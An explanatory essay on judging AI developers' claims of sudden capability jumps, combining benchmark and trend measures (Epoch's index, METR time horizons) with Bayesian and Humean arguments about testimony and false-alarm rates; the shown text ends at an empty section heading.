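# How much weight to give AI developers' claims of sudden, unprecedented capability gains

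## What developers announce and how progress is measured

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind usually publish test results when they release a new model. Sometimes a developer also makes a jump claim, which is a statement that the model is well above what earlier progress predicts, as Anthropic did when it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Governments, customers, rival companies and forecasters may want to act on a jump claim, but they cannot check it at first because only the developer has the model.

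Until someone else runs the model, anyone who accepts a developer's claim of a sudden capability gain is trusting the developer. How much weight the claim deserves depends on how likely such a jump was beforehand and how readily the developer would announce one that hadn't happened. Assessing either requires a measure of progress and attention to exactly what the developer has claimed.

### Four kinds of statement

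A single announcement can make several kinds of claim. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for the model of that name, reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. It also compares the model with the older GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of computer use, where Astra got 72.6% and Sol got 65.7%. It then offers an explanation, that the model combines years of research on several stages of training. Other announcements add a forecast. Each kind of claim has to be checked against different facts, and not everyone who can check one kind can check the others.

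A score is false if someone runs the same model on the same questions under the same conditions and gets a clearly different number. Those conditions include the harness (the software around a model in a test, which supplies its tools, memory and instructions), the amount of computation the model may use, and the rule for counting a success. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports a score of 62.5% for GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor OpenAI released on 17 November 2026, on a benchmark of spreadsheet and report analysis. That figure counts only the questions the model got right on all five attempts, so its single-attempt score must be at least as high. Anyone who has the model and the questions can repeat such a test. But OpenAI also published a result on GDPval v2, an internal test that an outsider without the tasks cannot repeat, however good their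 access to the model.

A comparison between models can also mislead when both scores are correct. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 percentage points higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. According to IBTimes UK, the two models ran at different reasoning settings, and Astra's score covered all 122 tasks while Fable's covered 113. After release, anyone with access to both models can run them on equal terms and overturn the claim if the lead disappears. On launch day, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second to Fable 5.2 on its own combined index, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). This doesn't refute OpenAI's claim, because the two rankings use different tests, but it shows how much a lead can depend on the choice of test.

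Explanations are much harder to check. Testing a developer's claim that a new training method caused a gain means training the same model without the method to see whether it does about as well, and hardly anyone outside the company can do that. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, came unusually close to being able to check such an explanation. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026, including data on training and computing power and the results of unreleased models. METR estimated that about 80% of a recent speed-up in Anthropic's progress came from using AI in the company's own development work, but considered the figure highly uncertain. Anthropic had the right to censor non-public information, and removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Readers of the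 public report therefore still have to rely on testimony, though mostly METR's rather than Anthropic's.

A forecast is the easiest of the four to check if it contains a quantity and a date, but checking it takes the longest. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that by the end of the year the best model would succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. Her 20th percentile was around 15 hours and her 80th around 40. By March, she already thought this forecast was much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra 2026). Anyone can check her forecast when the year ends, but a prediction that AI will "soon transform research" has no quantity or date to check.

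A claim of a sudden jump compares a new model's score with the trend line through earlier models' scores, rather than with a rival's score. It is reasonable to believe the score, doubt the trend line, and reserve judgment on the developer's explanation.

### Benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. On FrontierSWE v2, a coding benchmark, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 69.9%, GPT-6 Astra 65.5% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 61.2%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. But on AutomationBench, which covers business workflows, Gemini 4 Carbon came first of the three with 53.9%, followed by Fable 5.2 with 51.4% and GPT-6 Astra with 41.4%.

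The size of a gain varies from benchmark to benchmark even more than the ranking does. Between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, the FrontierSWE score rose from 56.3% to 69.9%, while the score on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, rose from 27.6% to 64.9%. Someone who wanted to present Fable 5.2 as a huge leap could cite only RoboDojo. With dozens of benchmarks, almost any new model will probably show a startling gain on at least one, so a jump on a single test is weak evidence of a general jump in capability.

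Benchmarks also become saturated when top models score too high for the benchmark to distinguish between them. A model that scores 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 can gain only two more points, so even a far better successor would get nearly the same score.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, addresses both problems with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number per model. The method resembles item response theory, the statistics behind many standardised exams. An examiner can put two pupils who sat different exams on one scale if enough other pupils sat both, because those pupils' results show which exam was harder.

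Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the version for AI models:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b controls how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0% to 100%. The predicted score is 50% when capability equals difficulty. Above that point, equal gains in capability produce smaller and smaller gains in score, so the benchmark saturates. The score is about 88% when the quantity in the outer brackets is 2, about 98% when it is 4, and about 99.8% when it is 6.

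Nobody observes C, D or α directly, so Ho and colleagues had a computer search for the values that best reproduced 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, so the scale has no natural zero. Epoch sets the scale of the ECI by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, a score of 150. Lee reports recent values of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

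A single score can hide differences between subjects. When Lee split the index by subject, Astra led in mathematics with 170 but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. The index is also least reliable at the top of the scale. Ho and colleagues suspect that they overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models have done well on them yet. A model far ahead of its predecessors gets much of its score from those benchmarks.

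A model can also score high on the ECI and still fall short at useful work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of the six, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### The time horizon

METR's measure, the time horizon, has more intuitive units. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) describes the procedure. METR records how long people with the right expertise take on a set of software and reasoning tasks, then runs models on the same tasks. It fits a curve to each model's successes and failures, with the chance of success falling as the human time grows. The horizon is the human time at which the curve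 passes 50%. A five-hour horizon therefore doesn't measure how long the model itself works, and it doesn't mean that the model is reliable on five-hour tasks.

Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, was estimated at about 12 hours, but Cotra notes that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test had few very long tasks, and METR could often only guess how long a person would need for them. The model was close to saturating the suite, so its horizon was hard to measure precisely enough to tell whether it was ahead of trend.

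METR updated the measure on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). The new suite has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review. In one open-ended task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

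In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, technology writer Ramez Naam argues that the time horizon overstates what models do in practice, because benchmark builders favour tasks that a program can mark. He relies on company data such as OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimated that in October the company's agents completed 46% of internal research tasks needing two to four hours of human work, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure was 35%. That puts the 50% point around two or three hours, far below 12 hours. The tasks and models differ, so this doesn't show that METR measured wrongly. But it is a good reason to read a jump in time horizon as a jump on tasks a program can mark, until there is evidence of broader gains.

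Equal proportional increases in time horizon may not represent equal progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute ones. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

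### Trends, level shifts and slope changes

A trend is a line fitted to earlier models' scores over time and used to predict the next model's score. A model is six months ahead of trend, for example, if the line would not have reached its current score for another six months.

On an invented index, the trend stands at 160 today and rises one point a month. A new model scores 166, so it is six months ahead. At least two histories could have produced that score. One is a level shift, in which developers make a one-off gain of six points and progress then continues at the old rate. Another is a slope change, in which the rate changes and stays changed. For example, if the rate doubled six months ago, when the trend stood at 154, scores would also have reached 166 by today.

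| | Today | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend | 160 | 172 | 184 |
| Level shift | 166 | 178 | 190 |
| Slope change | 166 | 190 | 214 |

The level shift and the slope change produce the same score today. After two years, the lead is still six months under the level shift but thirty months under the slope change. One model's score can't show which is under way, although a developer may assume a slope change in a forecast without saying so.

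Epoch AI fits a straight line to the index scores of models released since September 2024 that were the best at their release. The line rises 14 points a year. The equivalent line for older, non-reasoning models, which don't work through a problem at length before answering, rises 6 points a year. Models vary around the trend. For late April 2026, the trend value was about 160, and Epoch's 90% prediction interval for the next leading model extended to almost 165. At 14 points a year, a model had to be about four months ahead of trend to exceed the range of ordinary variation. Individual scores are also uncertain. The 90% interval for GPT-5.5 Pro, released that month, was nearly six points wide, equivalent to about five months of progress.

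The measured trend also depends on which models are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) concedes that public models alone would fit a single step up at Mythos, with no change of pace before or after. When METR added Anthropic's unreleased models, it estimated that the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The scores came from the Anthropic ECI (AECI), an internal version of the index whose values are not comparable with Epoch's. Outsiders could not have estimated this trend themselves, because it includes unreleased models and the AECI rests mostly on unpublished benchmarks.

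Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection in *General capability*. He argues that calling one improvement bigger than another requires a scale on which each unit is the same amount of "better", as degrees are for temperature, and that no measure of AI capability has this property. Scores can be used to rank models, but not to measure how far apart they are. Counting in months helps for a model that lags behind, because we can look up when the leading models passed the same score. It helps less for the leading model, because estimating its lead means extending a trend line past all the data, and a line that is straight on one scale will bend on another. A claim that a model is "six months ahead" should therefore always include the name of the index.

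### Bayes' rule in odds form

The measures give a rough idea of how likely a jump is before anyone announces one. Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, then tells a hearer how far the announcement should move that estimate. In words:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. Suppose the odds of a kitchen fire on a given evening are 1 to 1,000. These are the prior odds, before a smoke alarm sounds. Suppose also that the alarm goes off on 90% of evenings with a fire and on 3% of evenings without one, mostly because of toast. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the alarm is with a fire than without one, which here is 90 divided by 3, or 30. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the posterior odds, 30 to 1,000. That is a probability of about 3%, so toast is still a more likely cause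 of the alarm than a fire.

For a jump claim, let J stand for "the jump is real" and A for "the developer announces a jump":

P(J | A) / P(not J | A) = [P(J) / P(not J)] × [P(A | J) / P(A | not J)]

The bar means "given", so P(A | J) is the probability of the announcement given a real jump. P(J) is the prior probability of a real jump. P(A | not J) is the false-alarm rate, the probability that the developer would announce a jump if there were none.

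The probability that an announced jump is real depends heavily on the false-alarm rate, which is how often the developer would announce a jump when there was none. As an invented example, suppose a real jump has a prior probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and the developer would announce a real jump 80% of the time. If the false-alarm rate is 20%, the likelihood ratio is 4, the posterior odds are 4 to 9, and the probability of a real jump is 31%. If the false-alarm rate is 5%, the likelihood ratio is 16 and the same announcement raises the probability to 64%.

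## How a report is weighed against an unlikely event

In "Of Miracles" (1748), the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked when anyone should believe a witness who reports something that goes against all previous experience. His examples come mostly from religion, but his answer rests on general principles about testimony, which is any statement that people accept, if at all, because of who makes it. His rule is still a common starting point for judging unlikely reports, but it contains a mistake that is easy to repeat when judging claims of sudden AI capability gains.

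### Hume's maxim

In *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding*, Hume starts from the view that experience is our only guide to matters of fact, and that a wise man "proportions his belief to the evidence". He applies this to testimony too. We believe witnesses because we have found that reports usually match the facts, and experience also teaches us to believe some witnesses less than others. Hume says we become suspicious when, for example, witnesses contradict each other, have a doubtful character, have an interest in what they affirm, or insist on it too forcefully.

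Hume then considers how unusual the reported event is. The hearer has to weigh a reason to believe the witness, since witnesses are usually right, against a reason to doubt the event, since such events rarely or never happen. Hume quotes a Roman proverb about a statesman of great authority, "I should not believe such a story were it told me by Cato". He also defends an Indian prince who refused to believe the first accounts of frost. The prince had never seen water freeze, and Hume thinks he reasoned well in asking for very strong testimony, even though the accounts were true. So Hume accepts that a sound way of judging reports will sometimes reject a true one.

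When nobody has ever seen an exception, Hume calls this uniform experience a "proof", meaning a very strong argument from experience, not a mathematical demonstration. If the testimony is also strong enough to count as a proof, the stronger of the two wins, though with reduced force. His maxim is therefore that no testimony can establish a miracle unless its falsehood would be more miraculous than the event. When someone claims to have seen a dead man return to life, Hume asks whether it is more probable that the person is lying or mistaken, or that it happened, and he rejects the greater miracle.

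Under this rule, someone assessing a jump claim should compare the chance that the model is really far above trend with the chance that the developer is wrong. "The chance that the developer is wrong" can mean several things, and the answer can change greatly depending on which meaning they use.

### Price's lottery

Richard Price, who arranged the publication of Thomas Bayes's work on probability after Bayes died, saw the difficulty with Hume's rule within twenty years. Earman reprints his reply in *Hume's Abject Failure*. Price imagines a newspaper that is right only two times in three and mostly prints uncommon news, such as a death by lightning or the birth of triplets. Each event is rarer than a mistake in the newspaper, so under Hume's rule a reader should reject every report. But by assumption two thirds of the reports are true, so the reader would usually be wrong. Price's more extreme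 case is a lottery. The odds against drawing 50,000 tickets in any particular order are almost unimaginable, yet the most ordinary testimony convinces us that they were drawn in that order.

A simpler lottery, with invented numbers, shows why. It has a million tickets and one winner. A newspaper prints the right number 99% of the time, and its mistakes are spread evenly over the other numbers. Today it prints 482,916. The chance that this ticket would win was one in a million, while the chance of a mistake was one in a hundred. A mistake looks ten thousand times more likely than a win for this ticket, so a reader who takes Hume's maxim at face value won't believe the report.

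Bayes' rule gives a different answer. If 482,916 won, the newspaper had a 99% chance of printing it. If another ticket won, the newspaper would print 482,916 only if it made a mistake and happened to pick that number from the 999,999 wrong ones. The probability of that is about one in 100 million.

likelihood ratio = 0.99 ÷ (0.01 × 1/999,999) ≈ 99 million

posterior odds = (1 to 999,999) × 99 million ≈ 99 to 1

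The reader should therefore be 99% confident in the report, as with any other result the newspaper prints. The size of the lottery makes no difference, because adding tickets reduces the probability that 482,916 wins and the probability that it is falsely reported by the same factor.

This works only because the mistakes are spread evenly. Price knew this, and pointed out that we would readily believe that number 1,500 came up first but would hesitate over number 1, though the two are equally likely. Number 1 makes a better story, so someone might invent it. He also imagined people betting on a number before the draw. If a man who knew of the bet told them their number had come up, they would doubt him, but they would believe a stranger who had never heard of the bet.

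The effect can be huge. Suppose the newspaper is still right 99% of the time, but half of its mistakes consist of printing number 1. When number 1 hasn't won, there is now a 0.5% chance that the newspaper will print it anyway. The likelihood ratio for that report drops to 198, and the probability that number 1 really won is only about 1 in 5,000. If the newspaper prints any other number, the probability that the report is right is still more than 99%. The newspaper's overall accuracy is the same in both cases, so it can't alone determine whether to believe a particular report.

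### Yes-or-no claims

Price, by contrast, gave testimony too much weight. He thought that if an honest witness is wrong one time in ten, whatever he reports is nine to one likely, however improbable it was beforehand. One of his examples was a person who reaches in the dark into a heap of 99 white balls and one black ball, and takes out the black one. Earman uses a similar case to show that Price was mistaken. If the witness confuses each colour with the other one time in ten, a report of black has a likelihood ratio of 9. The prior odds are 1 to 99, so the posterior odds are 1 to 11, or a probability of about 8%. With one black ball in a thousand, the probability falls to 1 in 112.

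This case differs from the lottery in how many false reports are possible. A false lottery report could name any of 999,999 tickets, so it will almost never name the one in question. Someone who misreports the colour of a white ball can only call it black. Making the black ball rarer doesn't make that false report less likely, so the rarity counts fully against a report of black.

A claim of a sudden jump is usually closer to the ball example than to the lottery example, because the model is either well above trend or not. Suppose that 2% of new models are real jumps and that a developer would announce 90% of them. These figures are invented, and estimating the true share of jumps takes data on past models. Out of 1,000 releases, 20 would be real jumps and 980 would not.

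| False-alarm rate | Real jumps announced | False jumps announced | Chance that an announced jump is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| 1.8% | 18 | about 18 | about 50% |
| 0.5% | 18 | about 5 | 79% |

The result again depends mostly on the false-alarm rate. If the developer announced every real jump instead of 90% of them, the 27% in the first row would rise only to 29%.

The false-alarm rate that matters is how often the developer announces a jump when there hasn't been one. A developer might publish fifty correct benchmark scores with every release, but falsely announce a jump at one in twenty releases with no jump. Over twenty such releases, it would make 1,000 true statements and one false one. It would be 99.9% accurate overall, but its false-alarm rate for jumps would still be 5%. A developer that often gets scores slightly wrong, but almost never announces a jump without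 good reason, would deserve more belief when it announced one.

Real announcements mix the two cases. Suppose a developer reports a score of 71.3% on a test where the trend predicted 60%. The exact figure was unlikely beforehand, but so was every other exact figure, so this is no more reason to doubt the report than the long odds against any one ticket are to doubt a reported lottery result. The claim that the score is well above 60% needs strong support, because a developer with a product to sell is presumably more likely to err upwards than downwards. Extra decimal places or a long table of results add little support if the same optimism could have affected every figure.

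### Earman's attack and Millican's defence

John Earman, a philosopher of science, thinks Hume's essay fails almost completely. Peter Millican has defended it, though with large concessions. They disagree partly about what Hume meant, which matters little for judging AI developers' claims, but also about which probabilities a hearer should compare.

Earman reads Hume as giving any exception to uniform experience a probability of zero. If that is what Hume meant, no testimony could make a difference, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. The rule would also make some scientific research pointless. Earman (1993), in *Bayes, Hume, and Miracles*, gives the example of proton decay, which physicists spend much time and money looking for although past experience suggests that it never happens. Millican, in *Earman on Hume on Miracles*, replies that this isn't Hume's view.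 In a 1761 letter, Hume wrote that proofs come in degrees and that a weaker one gives way to a stronger. Millican seems to be right about Hume, but Earman is certainly right that the probability shouldn't be zero. Even if no earlier AI model had jumped above trend, the prior for a jump should be low but not zero.

The argument over the maxim is about what "falsehood" covers. Earman thinks that since we already know the witness has spoken, every probability should take that into account. On his reading, testimony establishes an event only if the event is more likely than not to have happened, given the testimony. This is true but useless, because it only restates the question. George Campbell made much the same complaint in 1762.

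Others have looked for a reading with more content. Donald Gillies and Jordan Howard Sobel compare the prior probability of the event with the probability that it doesn't happen and the witness reports it anyway. Rodney Holder instead compares the prior with the false-alarm rate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Miracles*, Holder's comparison is a fair approximation when the event is rare and a witness would almost certainly report it if it happened.

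Millican objects that most of these readings leave out four of Hume's words. Hume wrote that the testimony must be "of such a kind" that its falsehood would be more miraculous than the event. Millican takes this to mean that each kind of testimony has a typical rate of error, whatever it happens to report. If that rate is f and the event has prior probability m, then

probability of a true report of the event = m × (1 − f)

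probability of a false report of the event = (1 − m) × f

A report of an event is more likely to be true than false exactly when the source's error rate, f, is smaller than the event's probability, m. Hume's maxim is therefore more than a restatement, and Millican illustrates its use with a medical test. A condition affects one person in a million, and the test is wrong one time in a thousand, for both sick and healthy people. Fred tests positive. Among a billion people, the test would produce 999 true positives and 999,999 false ones, so Fred's chance of having the condition is only 1 in 1,002. Most people guess far higher because they forget how rare the condition is, an error psychologists call the base rate fallacy. Millican credits Hume with warning against this error more than two centuries before psychologists described it.

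| Reading of the maxim | The prior probability of the event must exceed | How it fares |
|---|---|---|
| Gillies and Sobel | the chance of no event plus a report of one | necessary for belief, but not enough |
| Holder | the chance of this report if there is no event | a good approximation for rare events |
| Millican | the typical error rate for this kind of testimony | works for Fred's test, fails for the lottery |

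(Earman's reading isn't in the table because it doesn't involve the prior directly.)

Millican himself concedes the failure in the last row. In 1967 a 100-to-1 outsider called Foinavon won the Grand National, a British horse race, after a pile-up at the 23rd fence stopped the leading horses. If one BBC race report in twenty contained a mistake, a mistake would be far more likely than Foinavon winning in this way. Listeners were still right to believe the radio, because a mistaken announcer would hardly have come up with that horse, jockey and fence. Mistakes also don't have to be equally common in both directions. On a foggy loch, someone may mistake a log for a monster much more often than the reverse.

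Millican therefore gives up the idea of a typical error rate and proposes a revised maxim. No testimony establishes an event unless such a report, when the event hasn't happened, would be even less probable than the event itself. For jump claims, this means comparing the false-alarm rate with the prior. Earman derives an exact version of the same comparison from Bayes' theorem, so on the point that matters here the two critics agree:

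belief exceeds 50% if P(J) > false-alarm rate × (1 − P(J)) ÷ P(A | J)

If the prior probability of a real jump is 2% and a developer has a 90% chance of announcing one, the false-alarm rate has to be below about 1.8% for an announced jump to be more likely real than not. A developer with a rate of 1.9% would pass Millican's revised test, because 1.9% is less than 2%, but the probability that the announced jump was real would be 49%. The test is close enough as a rule of thumb, since anyone's estimates of these numbers are rough.

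Earman also accepts part of Hume's remark about Cato, that for any witness who might be wrong, some story is too unlikely to believe on that witness's word. It doesn't follow that some story is too unlikely to believe on anyone's word. If a developer has a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, its report makes a jump with a 2% prior 79% likely, but a jump with a 0.1% prior only about 15% likely. A report from a source with a false-alarm rate a hundred times lower would make even the second jump about 95% likely. These calculations assume the false-alarm rate stays the same as claims get stranger, although a strange enough claim may itself be a reason to trust the speaker less.

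We still need the false-alarm rate. Hume thought that religious enthusiasts reported false miracles so often that their testimony carried no weight. Earman answers that other people can assign a lower rate without breaking any law of probability, and that only a count of actual cases could settle who is right. Even then, someone has to decide which cases to count. Enthusiasts in general may be easily fooled, but a group determined to keep false miracles out of its records may rarely be. A developer's false-alarm rate may likewise depend on whether we count all its past claims or only its announcements of sudden gains.

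In the second part of his essay, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Hume asks for witnesses with a reputation to lose and for events so public that a false report would be detected. John Leland, one of his early critics, replied that a good reputation can also help someone commit fraud. The risk of detection seems a better safeguard than reputation. A developer that exaggerates what a model can do just before selling it can expect customers to find out, but it is much less likely to be caught if no outsider will use the model.

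### The slogan about extraordinary claims

People often sum this up as "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence". The astronomer Carl Sagan popularised the slogan in 1979, but Deming (2016) points out in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?* that Sagan never defined "extraordinary". The wording probably comes from the sociologist Marcello Truzzi, and Skepticblog's *Wonderful Phenomena Demand Wonderful Evidence* (2012) traces similar thoughts to Hume and the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Earman finds the idea in the work of Peter Annet, another eighteenth-century sceptic, and considers it a platitude that Hume's opponents also accepted.

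The slogan "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" is correct under Bayes' rule if an extraordinary claim is one with a low prior and extraordinary evidence is evidence with a high likelihood ratio. To make a claim more likely than not, the ratio has to be greater than the odds against the claim. At a prior of 2%, those odds are 49 to 1. If a developer has a 90% chance of announcing a real jump and a 5% false-alarm rate, the ratio is only 18, which is too low. With a 0.5% false-alarm rate, the ratio is 180, which is more than enough.

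Sagan's dictum that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence misleads people when they expect the evidence to look extraordinary. In the lottery example, one line in an ordinary newspaper had a likelihood ratio of 99 million. Sean McMahon rejects the dictum partly because so much of modern science is bizarre and counter-intuitive. That is a good reason not to equate strangeness with a low prior, but a claim that does have a low prior still needs a high ratio. Deming is right that extraordinary evidence isn't a separate type of evidence, but his definition of it as an extraordinarily large number of observations is too narrow. A single report can be enough if it would almost never appear when the claim is false.

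Deming also says that a claim isn't extraordinary merely because it is novel. New AI models that set records are roughly what the trend predicts, so a developer's claim that a model is its best ever needs hardly any evidence. A claim that the model is far better than the trend predicted needs more, and the rarer such models have been, the more evidence it needs.

The slogan also encourages people to treat evidence that falls short of its standard as worthless. A likelihood ratio of 18 isn't enough to make the jump in the example probable, but it raises the probability from 2% to 27%. A government that would start preparing for a dangerous new capability at a one-in-four chance should therefore do so after that announcement, even though the announcement is probably false.

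## How often capabilities have jumped above trend

So far we have used an invented number for the prior probability of a real jump. We can estimate it roughly from past models by fitting a line to those that held the record when they came out, measuring how far each fell from the line, and counting how many were as far above it as the new model is supposed to be. If one record model in twenty was that far above the line, the prior is about 5%.

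Counting only models that set a new record is a better way to measure how often jumps happen than counting all models. A developer claiming a jump is usually saying that its model beats the previous best, so the relevant comparison is how far new leaders usually exceed the previous best. Epoch AI's September 2026 table of ECI scores covers well over a hundred models, but most were behind the leaders at release, and including them would make jumps look much rarer.

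### The record on the Epoch Capabilities Index

From September 2024 to June 2026, thirteen reasoning models in Epoch's table set a record at release. Their scores closely follow a trend of 14 points a year, with a standard deviation around it of about 1.2 points, or one month of progress. OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, was the furthest above the trend, by 1.7 points, or about six weeks of progress. Judging by these models alone, a model six months ahead of trend would have no precedent.

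But Epoch starts this line at the first reasoning models, and the biggest jump in the table came with those models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130.0 in June 2024. Twelve weeks later, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, which scored 135.8 and 136.6. At the older trend of 6 points a year, the record would have risen by 1.4 points in that time. Instead, o1-preview scored 5.8 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That is 4.4 points more than expected, or about nine months of progress at the old rate.

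New models broke the record 17 times between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. If we judge later models by the new rate of 14 points a year, only the step to the o1 models in September 2024 beat the trend by more than 4 points. But nobody knew the new rate when the full o1 model came out in December 2024, and by the old rate that model also beat the trend by about 4.5 points. So one or two of the 17 steps, or 6% to 12%, were large.

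With only 17 steps, one case is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 25% (90% confidence interval). The count also depends on which line we use as the trend. Two other Epoch analyses date the change of pace to April 2024, before there were any reasoning models. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the index rose about 8 points a year before that month and about 15 afterwards. If so, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was already on the faster trend, and o1-preview was hardly a jump.

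| Trend used to judge o1-preview | Predicted score | Gap | Lead at that trend's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line through the five record models up to June 2024 | 129.2 | +6.6 | 34 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet plus 6 points a year | 131.4 | +4.4 | 9 months |
| Epoch's line through ten non-reasoning models, up to February 2025 | 132.6 | +3.2 | 6 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet plus 15 points a year | 133.4 | +2.3 | 2 months |
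| Epoch's line through the reasoning models | 137.3 | −1.5 | 1 month behind |

The first row uses only models that were out at the time, which had been improving so slowly that o1-preview looks almost three years early. The last row uses models that came later, so o1-preview is slightly below the trend it helped to start. Epoch's line for non-reasoning models has a 90% prediction interval about ten points wide in September 2024, and both o1 models fall inside it. A strict statistical test on that line would therefore not have flagged the most important step in the table as unusual.

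The scores also change when Epoch AI adds new results. Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 in the mid-2026 data that Epoch used to compare how long each model had led the index, and 162.5 in the September table. That 1.5-point revision is bigger than the typical distance between a record model and the trend line.

### Epoch's study of acceleration

The o1 models may have marked a one-off jump, the start of faster progress, or both. Epoch AI investigated this in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) using four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index Epoch built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark on which models write machine-learning code.

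Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a single straight line. Another used separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and a third used an algorithm to determine whether and where to put a break. The rest bent upwards by different amounts, the most extreme being a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a fixed date. A flexible curve can always fit old data, so Epoch judged the curves by how well they predicted new data. It fitted each curve to the early models and measured its errors on later ones, mainly over the following six months. Then it added one more data point and repeated the test.

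Epoch found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of the four measures. Separate trend lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions overall. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. The clearest jump on record was therefore both a level shift and a change in slope, which have very different consequences for a forecast.

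WeirdML was the exception, since a single straight line predicted its scores best. Epoch suggests this is because the benchmark gives models only five attempts and no external tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. But WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a break.

Epoch cautions that its study doesn't establish exactly how progress is accelerating, because several of the upward-bending curves did nearly as well as the two lines. The three measures that sped up are also not independent confirmations, since they consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily train models to do better. Epoch links the acceleration to reasoning models, but developers also began using more computation per answer and more reinforcement learning (training by trial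 and reward) within the same few months, and the study doesn't show which of these caused it.

### How soon a change of pace shows up

Ho and colleagues used simulations to test how quickly an acceleration can be detected. They created artificial models with known capabilities, doubled the rate of improvement at the start of 2027, and gave each model scores on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks. Then they estimated capabilities from the scores alone, fitted a line with one bend, and counted an acceleration as detected when the slope was sufficiently steeper after the bend than before it.

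With a realistic amount of noise, the method detected the doubling after two to three months. Noise affected detection time far more than the size of the acceleration did. Raising the noise from half the baseline to four times the baseline made detection take about four times as long on average, while the method detected a fourfold acceleration only slightly sooner than a twofold one.

The method also raises many false alarms. When Ho and colleagues ran it on simulated data with no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. Even if the method caught every real doubling, a detection would have a likelihood ratio of only about 2.6, enough to raise a 10% prior to 23%. A bend in a chart a few months after an announcement is therefore weak support for the claim. Ho and colleagues recommend the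 method only for flagging possible accelerations for closer study.

On real data, the test by Ho and colleagues found a bend in April 2024, after which progress was 1.95 times as fast. This was just below their threshold of 2, so the test did not report the acceleration that Epoch later found on three measures. The method also assumes a single sharp bend, and Ho and colleagues say real accelerations may be more gradual.

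The date and size of an acceleration also depend on the measure. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a 90% acceleration on the ECI in April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon in October 2024. Anyone who can choose both the measure and the breakpoint has a lot of control over how dramatic a change looks, and this also applies to the slope ratios Anthropic published for Claude Mythos Preview.

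### Jumps in other technologies

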